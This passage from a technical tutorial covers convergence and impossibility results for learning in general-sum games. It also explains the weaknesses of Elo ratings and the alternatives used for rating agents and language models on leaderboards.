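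Diversity may therefore help even a developer who only wants to reach an equilibrium. *Code-Space Response Oracles*, in which a language model writes the strategies as computer programs, suggests one reason. The equilibrium mixture often puts most of its weight on the newest strategy, so the next response may learn to beat that opponent and little else.

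## General-sum games: many equilibria and no rule known to reach one

In a general-sum game, exploitability is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player a fixed payoff, and different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs. Reducing exploitability step by step may not lead to an equilibrium.

### Which side of the road

Two drivers who meet on a road, like the two agents in the corridor, earn 1 each if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each picks a side at random with equal probability, which earns them only ½ each on average. Exploitability is zero in all three, so it can't help choose among them, a problem called equilibrium selection.

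Unlike players in a two-player zero-sum game, the drivers can't combine strategies from different equilibria and get another equilibrium. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, each could gain 1 by switching, so exploitability is 2.

Reducing exploitability can also make both drivers worse off. Suppose each keeps left with probability 0.7. Each earns 0.58 on average and could earn 0.7 by switching alone to always keeping left, so exploitability, summed over both drivers, is 0.24. If each driver follows the gradient of its own payoff, both end up always keeping left. If they instead use gradient descent on exploitability, they end up choosing sides at random and earn only 0.5 each on average.

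In other games, descending exploitability stops at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose a leader earns 1 for going right and 0 for going left, whatever the follower does, and the follower earns 1 for going the same way as the leader. In the only equilibrium, both go right. Both players start on the left, and p is the leader's probability of going right. The table shows what each player could gain by switching while the follower stays on the left.

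| p | Leader's possible gain | Follower's possible gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With very small steps, descent stops at p = 0.5, because raising p further would increase the follower's possible gain faster than it reduced the leader's. Changing the follower's strategy doesn't help either, because left and right give it the same payoff when p is 0.5. If each player had raised its own payoff instead, they would have reached the equilibrium.

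### What uncoupled learners cannot do

Learners that pursue their own payoffs and ignore exploitability face a different obstacle, which Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) describe in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. The paper calls a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Ordinary gradient learning is uncoupled, but symplectic gradient adjustment is not, because each player's correction uses the other players' losses.

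Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one half.

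Now suppose player 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses one action with probability 1.1/2.1, about 0.52, and the others still choose each action with equal probability. A rule that converges in this game must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 0.52 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.

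The same argument works for any small displacement and for all three players. Near the equilibrium of the original game, the rule therefore doesn't pull a player back when that player alone has moved away. For the equilibrium to be stable in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense, the strengths of the three players' pulls must add up to a positive number. Here they add up to zero, so the rule must fail to converge in at least one of these games.

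The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use only the players' current strategies. It doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so changing how rational they are would not avoid the result. Uncoupled rules can still converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player's payoffs determine the other's.

Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. No uncoupled method guarantees this if players remember only one round and their rule doesn't change over time.

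However, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exceptions are rare when there are many players and each has relatively few actions. In its method, each player randomly either switches to a best response or keeps its current action. This prevents players from endlessly switching at the same time, like two drivers who both leave a crowded road for the same empty one. Among randomly drawn games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties, the share in which the method can fail shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

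This result is much more hopeful than the worst case, but it doesn't limit how long the search takes. It also doesn't cover games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large random games. Games that arise in training aren't random draws, so their share of failures could be higher or lower.

### Games with nowhere acceptable to stop

In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) considers a wider class of methods, including those that use other players' losses. Letcher calls a method reasonable if it can stop only where every player's gradient is zero and if it almost never converges to a strict maximum, where every player could lower its own loss by moving in any direction.

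These modest conditions are enough to prevent convergence in some games. In one of Letcher's examples, the player who controls x has loss

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the player who controls y has the negative of this loss. Both gradients are zero only at (0, 0), which is a strict maximum. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the squared distance from (0, 0) changes at rate

2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴)

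This is positive at any distance between 0 and 1 and negative at any distance above √2. Training therefore ends up in the ring between distances 1 and √2 and keeps moving, because no point in the ring has zero gradients. Letcher proves that symplectic gradient adjustment, optimistic updates and several other methods also fail to settle in this game from almost every starting point, if their learning rates are small enough.

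This example is zero-sum, so the difficulty isn't confined to general-sum games. It is consistent with the good behaviour of zero-sum games with payoff tables, because its losses curve in ways that a payoff table can't produce.

In Letcher's second example, both players' losses grow without limit as the parameters do. With a single learner, such a loss always has a minimum, but in this two-player game the only point with zero gradients is again a strict maximum. A method can diverge to infinite losses, converge to the strict maximum, stop where some player could still improve, or keep moving forever. In 1,000 runs with a learning rate of 0.01, the methods Letcher tested always kept moving.

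Training may not reach a good stopping point even when a game has one. Letcher shows that a game can have a strict minimum and no other point with zero gradients, yet training reaches the minimum only if it starts within an arbitrarily small region around it.

These games also rule out an objective in the progress sense. If a reasonable method keeps the parameters bounded, no continuous function with a lower bound can decrease at every step until training stops. But the examples have only two parameters, and Letcher leaves open whether large GANs or multi-agent reinforcement learning behave the same way.

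### A loop of equilibria

Even a rule that can use everyone's payoffs and ignore gradients faces a limit. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the rule is continuous and deterministic and depends only on the current strategies. Its proof uses the following game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| | A | B | C |
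|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

If both players choose A, the column player can switch to C without losing anything. The row player can then switch to B, also without loss. Continuing in this way takes the players from (A, A) through (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A) back to (A, A). All six pairs are equilibria, and so is every mixture between neighbouring pairs. These equilibria form a closed loop, and the players' combined payoff along it ranges from 2 to −1.

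A rule that converged to this whole loop from every starting point would have to pull the space of strategies onto it continuously. That is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't, much as a rubber sheet can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Every rule must therefore fail to converge to the loop from some starting points.

The theorem depends on a strong definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent points to be exactly the equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the process can start there and return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. In this game, a rule that moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges in the ordinary sense but doesn't meet that requirement.

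The game is also degenerate, meaning that it has coincidental ties between actions. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks these ties and leaves only isolated equilibria. The researchers obtain a more robust result for approximate equilibria, from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, they calculate that the approximate equilibria still form a looped band for ε up to about 0.09. For a fixed ε in this range, the impossibility result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, again under the strong definition of convergence.

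### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

Most games have no such ties, and for these games convergent rules do exist. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the obstacle is computing the rules' steps. They call a rule locally tractable if the work per step grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game, however many steps the rule takes.

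Their results involve two classes of problem from complexity theory, P and PPAD. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. PPAD contains the search problems that we can efficiently convert into finding a Nash equilibrium. Such a problem always has a solution, but the standard proof of this follows a path that may pass through exponentially many points. If P equalled PPAD, a computer could find equilibria efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that the two classes are equal, though nobody has ruled it out.

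The simplest convergent rule picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it. The distance to that equilibrium falls at every step, so this distance is a Lyapunov function. But computing even the first step is as hard as finding an equilibrium, because the step shows which line the equilibrium lies on, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find any equilibrium on a given line efficiently. In a two-player game, the conditions for equilibrium become quadratic inequalities in one variable, the position along the line. An efficient program for computing the steps would therefore give an efficient way to find an equilibrium, and P would equal PPAD.

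The second rule points less directly at an equilibrium. A game without ties has an odd number of equilibria, and the rule divides the space of strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium. To keep the motion continuous across the boundaries, it bends the players' paths so that they rarely point straight at any equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, there is only one region and the paths don't bend.

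We could therefore use an efficient program for this rule to test whether a game has more than one equilibrium. We would pick a random point, compute one step, and check whether the line in that direction contains an equilibrium. If it does, the game almost certainly has only one. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such a program would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of one kind of error.

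### Why a usable Lyapunov function is unlikely

Both rules have Lyapunov functions, so training by either would have an objective in the progress sense. The main theorem in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* is about whether anyone could compute such a function.

The theorem also involves the classes PLS and CLS. PLS contains search problems in which we can efficiently score any candidate and look for a better one, and a solution is a candidate that the search can't improve. CLS contains the problems in both PPAD and PLS. Finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops is one of the hardest problems in CLS. If PPAD equalled CLS, finding a Nash equilibrium would be no harder than finding such a point, apart from the time an efficient conversion takes.

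Suppose a locally tractable rule converged to equilibrium in every game and had an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. We could then find an equilibrium by local search, using one step of the rule to try to improve a set of strategies and the Lyapunov function to score it. The search could stop only at an equilibrium, so finding one would be a PLS problem, and so would every other problem in PPAD. Since CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS, PPAD would equal CLS.

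The proof assumes that the rule reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps, using numbers of limited length, but it doesn't assume that the rule converges quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that PPAD and CLS differ, but they haven't proved it.

Exploitability is easy to compute from a two-player payoff table. But the theorem implies that, unless PPAD equals CLS, no locally tractable rule that meets its conditions can, in every game, lower exploitability at each step until it reaches an equilibrium. In the leader and follower example, one such attempt got stuck.

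Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even a convergent rule without a computable Lyapunov function can't be locally tractable unless P equals PPAD.

| If a locally tractable rule existed that... | ...then | Status |
|---|---|---|
| moved straight towards one equilibrium in every game | P = PPAD | Theorem |
| followed the sliced-region construction in every game without ties | NP = RP | Theorem |
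| converged in every game and had a computable Lyapunov function | PPAD = CLS | Theorem |
| converged in every game | P = PPAD | Conjecture |

The researchers also explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove. A natural proof would query the rule at a moderate number of points and use its answers to find an equilibrium. They show that an adversary can defeat this approach if P and PPAD differ. The adversary first answers with tiny steps from a well-known rule, then produces a convergent rule that agrees with all those answers. Because the questioner could have computed the steps alone, the answers reveal nothing new about where the equilibria are. This style of proof is therefore unlikely to succeed, but that isn't evidence that the conjecture is false.

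### Settling for correlated equilibria

One response is to use a weaker solution concept than Nash equilibrium, such as correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action. No player can expect to gain by disobeying if the others obey.

In the Hawk-Dove game, two players can do better by letting a shared coin flip assign their roles. If they randomise separately in equilibrium, they earn ½ each on average. If the coin decides who plays hawk and who plays dove, one earns 2 and the other 0, so they earn 1 each on average. The player assigned dove has no reason to disobey, because fighting the hawk would earn −1 instead of 0.

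The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in a game given as a payoff table. Finding a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

Learners' shared history can coordinate them, so they don't need an actual mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria even though they can't always reach Nash equilibria. They suggest, only half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which coordination must come from either the learning rule or the equilibrium concept.

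The convergence applies to the record of joint play, so a developer can't average each player's behaviour separately, as they can in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose our two drivers both keep left on odd days and right on even days. They never collide, and their joint record is a correlated equilibrium. But each driver's average is half left and half right, and two drivers who independently follow that average collide half the time.

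Low regret guarantees a still weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player must decide before hearing any recommendation whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action. Milionis and colleagues stress that even when average play converges, day-to-day play may be periodic or even chaotic.

Correlated equilibria don't solve the selection problem, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. They don't always improve welfare either. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is still for both players to defect.

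### Accepting cycles as the outcome

Another response is to stop treating cycles as failures. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that any continuous process in a closed, bounded space has a function that falls everywhere except on the chain recurrent points, and that is constant on each connected group of these points. Training therefore always has an objective in a weak version of the progress sense, if we let it end in a cycle as well as at a single point. This doesn't conflict with Letcher's result, which concerns functions that keep falling until the parameters stop moving.

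Such a function may be uninformative. In the circling game, every path returns to its starting point, so every point is chain recurrent and the function is constant. The set of chain recurrent points can also change abruptly when the game changes slightly. If we add even a tiny penalty that pulls both players towards (0, 0), every path spirals inwards and only (0, 0) remains recurrent. Milionis and colleagues doubt that chain recurrence is the right tool because it is this sensitive and learning rules are only rough models of behaviour. They prefer coarser descriptions that survive small changes.

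Biggar and colleagues propose describing a game by where learning leads. Their description maps a probability distribution over starting strategies to the probability of ending at each attractor of the replicator dynamics, whether a point or a cycle. In the driving game, if all starting strategies are equally likely, "both left" and "both right" each have probability one half. This makes selection among outcomes part of the solution, but the result depends on the chosen learning rule and starting distribution. They conjecture that efficient algorithms can compute the attractors and find which one a given start leads to.

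Whether a cycle is acceptable also depends on the application. Letcher says cycles may be legitimate solutions, but warns that oscillating predictions in a self-driving car could kill people.

### Deciding what the learning is for

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2007), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argued that researchers should state their purpose before judging a method. They found that the field was mixing several purposes without saying so, which made results hard to compare. They distinguished five agendas:

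- computing a property of a game, such as an equilibrium, with learning as the algorithm
- describing how people, animals or organisations learn from each other
- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium, so that no player gains by adopting a different rule
- designing agents that learn to cooperate for a shared reward
- designing an agent that earns a high reward among other agents with their own interests

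The impossibility results matter more for some of these agendas than for others. If the aim is to compute an equilibrium, the learning algorithm can be given everyone's payoffs, which avoids Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem but not the complexity results. If the aim is to describe real behaviour, a cycle may be the correct answer. For designers of cooperative agents, the shared reward is an exact potential, so the main problem is choosing among equilibria.

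Some replies questioned the scope of this scheme. Stone (*Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, 2007) objected that multi-agent learning in AI includes problems that game theory cannot usefully frame. Tuyls and Parsons (*What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, 2007) agreed with much of the original article but found the field's central concerns rather narrow.

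An agent that seeks a high reward for itself may have good reason to avoid equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game that two players repeat many times.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than Up, whatever the column player does. But if the row player always chooses Down, an attentive column player learns to choose Left, and the row player earns 2 and the column player 1. If the row player instead keeps choosing Up, this teaches the column player to choose Right, and they earn 3 and 2. In the one-round game, exploitability is 0 at Down and Left and 1 at Up and Right, so a developer who minimised it would choose the outcome where both players earn less.

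## Rating agents when no single ranking exists

Developers often want one score per agent so they can choose a checkpoint, publish a leaderboard or decide which model to build on. They usually use the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players. Anyone can compute Elo ratings from a record of wins and losses, even if the players have no consistent ranking. But in that case, the ratings can predict the wrong winner, or change when someone adds a copy of an existing player.

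### The Elo model and its fit

Each player i has a rating r_i, and the model predicts that i beats j with probability

p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings predict an even match. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points predicts odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. Only the differences matter, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions.

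After each match, player i's rating changes by K(S − p_ij), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p_ij is the predicted probability that i beats j. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal. Against someone rated 400 points lower, the player gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss. Leaderboards still use this rule. In the online arena of *SlopBench* (2026), visitors pick the sloppier of two texts written by language models, and the arena updates the models' ratings with K = 32.

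In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that each rating update is a gradient step on a standard loss for predicted probabilities, −S log p_ij − (1 − S) log(1 − p_ij). Fitting the ratings therefore follows the gradient of an objective, even when the training that produced the players did not.

When every player meets every other equally often, the best-fitting ratings make each player's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. A higher-rated player has more predicted wins than a lower-rated one, so the ratings rank players by total wins. They preserve little else, and many different tables of results lead to the same ratings.

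The ratings reproduce the odds of every match-up exactly only if, for any three players A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. This is another version of the loop test for potential functions, with log odds in place of gains.

### Cycles and the choice of opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, each action wins one of its two match-ups. Elo gives all three actions the same rating, because equal ratings predict half a win in each match-up, which adds up to the correct total. It therefore can't predict the winner of any match-up.

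The same thing can happen with real programs, though less neatly. Balduzzi, Tuyls and their co-authors fitted ratings to the results of eight Go programs, three of which form a cycle. The three are a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning), another version with a policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program called Zen.

| Match-up | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
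|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups. Multidimensional Elo, which the same paper introduces, predicts all three correctly. In its simplest form, it gives each player a rating and a position in a disc. It adds the result of the disc game to the difference in ratings, then converts the sum to a probability. It can use more discs if one isn't enough. The drawback is that ratings alone no longer predict who will win.

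When agents beat each other in a cycle, their Elo ratings also depend on how often each pair plays. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, the ratings are equal. If A and C never meet, A ends up 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C. The ratings then imply that A has a 90% chance of beating C, when the true chance is 25%. Leaving out a different pair puts a different player on top.

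Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever no ratings fit exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. They also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. But many competitions match players by their current ratings, so the schedule changes as the ratings do. Hamilton and his co-authors say this explains an earlier finding that such ratings may never settle.

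### When the player who beats everyone comes second

Elo can rank players wrongly even when there are no cycles. In Bertrand and colleagues' three-player contests, player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3. The table shows the Elo fit for γ = 0.51 and δ = 0.99, with player 3's rating set to 0.

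| Player | Expected wins in two matches | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 | 136 |
| 2 | 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48 | 256 |
| 3 | 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 | 0 |

Player 1 is favoured against every opponent, but its Elo rating is 120 points below player 2's. Elo therefore gives player 1 a 33% chance of winning their match, when the true chance is 51%. Let γ be player 1's chance of beating each of its two opponents, and δ be player 2's chance of beating player 3. Since the ratings follow total wins, player 2 ranks first whenever 1 − γ + δ > 2γ, or δ > 3γ − 1. With γ = 0.51, any δ above 0.53 is enough. If player 1 wins at least two thirds of its matches against each opponent, player 2 cannot overtake it.

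Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. The rating is wrong for someone who wants to know which player wins a direct match. But if the players will keep facing each other equally often, player 2 does win more overall: it wins 74% of its matches, while player 1 wins 51%.

Bertrand and colleagues propose disc ratings, which give each player a strength s and a consistency c. The logarithm of the odds that i beats j is

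c_i c_j (s_i − s_j)

If every consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite. A player with low consistency has results close to even against everyone. In the example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.013, 3.03 and 1.52 reproduce all the win rates and rank player 1 first. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model can fit any three players.

A better test is to predict match-ups that the model hasn't seen. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in the tables from the spinning-top study and predicted them from the rest. On average, disc ratings predicted the hidden results better than Elo did. They also predicted better than multidimensional Elo, while using fewer numbers per player. They had no advantage on tables of pure noise, where extra numbers only helped the model fit random variation.

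If players form a cycle, no set of positive consistencies can fit it, and the two numbers no longer give a ranking. For strong human chess players on Lichess, all the consistencies were positive once the researchers kept only pairs with more than 80 games. Professional StarCraft II results looked less transitive, even for pairs with over 200 games.

### Adding a copy changes the order

Suppose player 1 now beats each of the other two 60% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 75% of the time. Player 1 averages 1.2 wins from two matches and player 2 averages 1.15, so player 1 leads by 12 Elo points. If a second copy of player 3 is added, player 1 averages 1.8 wins from three matches and player 2 averages 1.9. Player 2 now leads by about 19 points, although the win rate between any two players has not changed.

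*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding copies of a player can also make Elo's predictions less accurate. In its example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, Elo gives A a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, the reported prediction falls to 63%, because the fit now depends mostly on matches against B, which suggest that A and C are fairly close in strength.

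Elo averages over whichever opponents are in the data, so a developer who enters many similar checkpoints can raise or lower the ratings of unrelated agents, unless the ratings fit every match-up exactly. Balduzzi, Tuyls and their co-authors warn that this can cause trouble when a training method uses Elo to decide which agents to develop further. An average score over a set of tasks has the same weakness, because near-identical tasks count several times.

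### What happens when developers chase the rating

On language-model leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, users write prompts and choose the better of two models' answers. The mix of prompts affects the ratings just as the mix of opponents does. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if developers build models to maximise such a rating.

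The researchers answered this with a simulation. Each prompt tests several skills with weights that add up to 1, and each model has a level of competence in every skill. A model's margin over another on a prompt is the weighted difference in their competence. Each round adds a new model built to have the highest rating. They ran 32 trials and tracked skill entropy, a measure of how evenly competence is spread across the skills.

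Under Elo, skill entropy fell consistently. To see why, suppose the average prompt weights coding at 0.5, maths at 0.3 and writing at 0.2. One extra unit of coding competence raises the average margin by 0.5, while one extra unit of writing competence raises it by only 0.2, so a developer who follows the rating keeps investing in coding. Some simulations also added new prompts, each chosen from 64 candidates because it best separated the existing models. This made the specialisation worse, since the models already differed most in the skills that developers had been improving.

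The simulation shows that the incentive exists, but not that it has shaped any real model. Liu and colleagues say they can't replicate language-model development at scale or separate the effect of leaderboards from other influences on it. The simulated developers also care only about the rating and can improve every skill equally easily. If the prompts reflect what users need, some specialisation may even be useful.

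### How consistent are model judges?

Many benchmarks replace human voters with a language model that compares two answers. The model's preferences can form cycles, as people's can. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) gave two judge models answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark. They counted how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction were inconsistent.

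| Judge | Most distinct trio of models | Most similar trio of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.4% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance. Most of its inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which affected over 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes formed cycles even when its verdicts didn't depend on the order of the answers, so position bias isn't the only cause of cycles.

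These cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. No three models formed a cycle when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders. However, the results were still not additive. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Elo model, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

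Small discrepancies like this one matter when a benchmark compares every model with a single baseline, as AlpacaEval does. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. When they compared every pair of models and fitted Elo-style ratings to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

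Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist slightly reduced the inconsistencies, but asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing ties increased them. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompting as limited, and proposes cleaning the data used to train judges. Both judges in Xu and colleagues' study are old, so their error rates may not apply to the judges that benchmarks use today.

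*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) measures the gap between Elo ratings from eight model judges and ratings from human votes. For Persian prompts, the average error was 355 points, enough to turn an even match into a predicted 89% win. Calibrating the ratings cut the error by 74–85% in every language but left the order of the models about as accurate as before. Ratings can therefore put models in a reasonable order while badly overstating the gaps between them.

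### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi, Tuyls and their co-authors designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent doesn't change any ratings. The method treats the table of results as a zero-sum game in which each of two players picks an agent. It finds the equilibrium mixture of agents, using the most evenly spread one if there are several, and rates each agent by its average result against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, each action has a weight of one third. If someone adds a second copy of scissors, the two copies split that third, and no rating changes.

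Nash averaging also gives the right winner in the example with win rates of 0.51 and 0.99. The equilibrium contains only player 1, who beats everyone, so the ratings depend only on results against player 1. Players 2 and 3 each win 49% of those matches, so they receive the same rating even though one beats the other 99% of the time.

The same loss of information occurs when researchers rate agents on tasks. One player in the game picks an agent and the other picks tasks on which the agents do badly, so most tasks may get no weight. Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Only four Atari games got any weight, and four agents tied for first. When the researchers added a human player and a random agent, four Atari games again got all the weight, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, 86.5% of the weight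 went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents. Voting methods use only these rankings, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game are worth a point in another. In one of their examples, three athletes compete in five events, and athlete C beats each of the other two, compared one at a time, in most events. Elo gives C the same rating as A, but several voting methods always choose an agent that beats every rival in this way.

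Of the nine methods they compared, only maximal lotteries had all three of the properties they wanted:

- An agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head votes wins.
- Near-copies of an agent don't affect the result.
- If two separate groups of tasks choose the same winner, so does the combined group.

Maximal lotteries find the equilibrium of a zero-sum game whose payoffs are vote margins. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this method, extended to other payoffs. Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the method, much as Nash clustering removes successive layers from a table of results. On AgentBench, GPT-4 was the sole winner, and cycles appeared only below sixth place.

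Alpha-rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, scores agents using a model of evolution. In the model, everyone in a population uses the same agent. Occasionally a mutant appears with a different agent, which usually takes over if it beats the current one. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run. Bertrand and colleagues note that this method avoids the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games.

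Copying an action can still change alpha-rank's scores, though. In rock-paper-scissors, each action scores one third if winning mutants always take over and losing ones never do. Adding a copy of scissors changes the scores to 40% for rock, 20% for paper and 40% for the two scissors actions combined. Paper's share falls because two kinds of mutant can now replace it instead of one.

Language-model leaderboards call for at least three players, since each comparison involves two models and a prompt. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) extended equilibrium ratings to such games, but *Deviation Ratings* points out that this extension doesn't guarantee immunity to copies. Liu and colleagues set up a game that does have it:

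- A "king" picks a model and earns more when the judge prefers that model's answer.
- A "rebel" picks a rival model and earns the opposite, with the maximum loss if it picks the king's model.
- A third player picks the prompt and earns more when the two answers differ more in quality.

A model's rating is the change in the king's payoff from switching to that model at equilibrium. Such a game can have many equilibria, and the usual ways of choosing one start from equal weights on all strategies. If one of two strategies appears ten times, its copies together start with 91% of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similar the strategies' payoffs are and divide the starting weight equally between groups of copies. The method in *Deviation Ratings* does not require choosing an equilibrium.

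In the simulation of developers optimising for a leaderboard, these ratings preserved the spread of skills. Once the models became good at one skill, prompts that tested it no longer separated the best models, and the weight moved to prompts that tested other skills.

The researchers also tried the ratings on 17 real models and 500 prompts. They added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it was still first in the equilibrium ratings after 500 copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and models may favour their own answers, so Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective ranking. The comparison between the two rating methods is more trustworthy than Gemini's first place, because both methods used the same verdicts.

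Researchers disagree about whether a rating should ignore repeated prompts. If a thousand users ask for help with the same kind of task, counting their requests only once ignores real demand. Lanctot and colleagues object that such a method leaves evaluators no way to give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues reply that protection against copied models alone isn't enough on an open leaderboard, where anyone can submit prompts.

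| Method | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | One number per player, updated after each match | Cycles, and immunity to copies |
| Multidimensional Elo | Predictions for players in cycles | A single ranking, and immunity to copies |
| Disc ratings | The order in some transitive games that Elo gets wrong | A ranking when players form cycles |
| Nash averaging | Immunity to copies of agents and tasks | Most of the task data, and many differences between weaker agents |
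| Alpha-rank | Scores for games whose equilibria are hard to compute | Immunity to copies |
| Maximal lotteries | Immunity to copied agents, with no need for comparable scores | The size of each win, and immunity to copied tasks |
| Liu and colleagues' equilibrium ratings | Immunity to copies of models and prompts | Low cost, because they need a full table of comparisons |

### Where Elo is good enough

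The alternatives to Elo that use equilibria need results for every pairing. Liu and colleagues collected eight verdicts for each pair of models on each prompt, or at least 544,000 in total. Elo needs only enough matches to connect the players. Xu and colleagues found that a new model can join a leaderboard of 20 by facing about five well-chosen opponents and get nearly the same rating as if it had faced them all.

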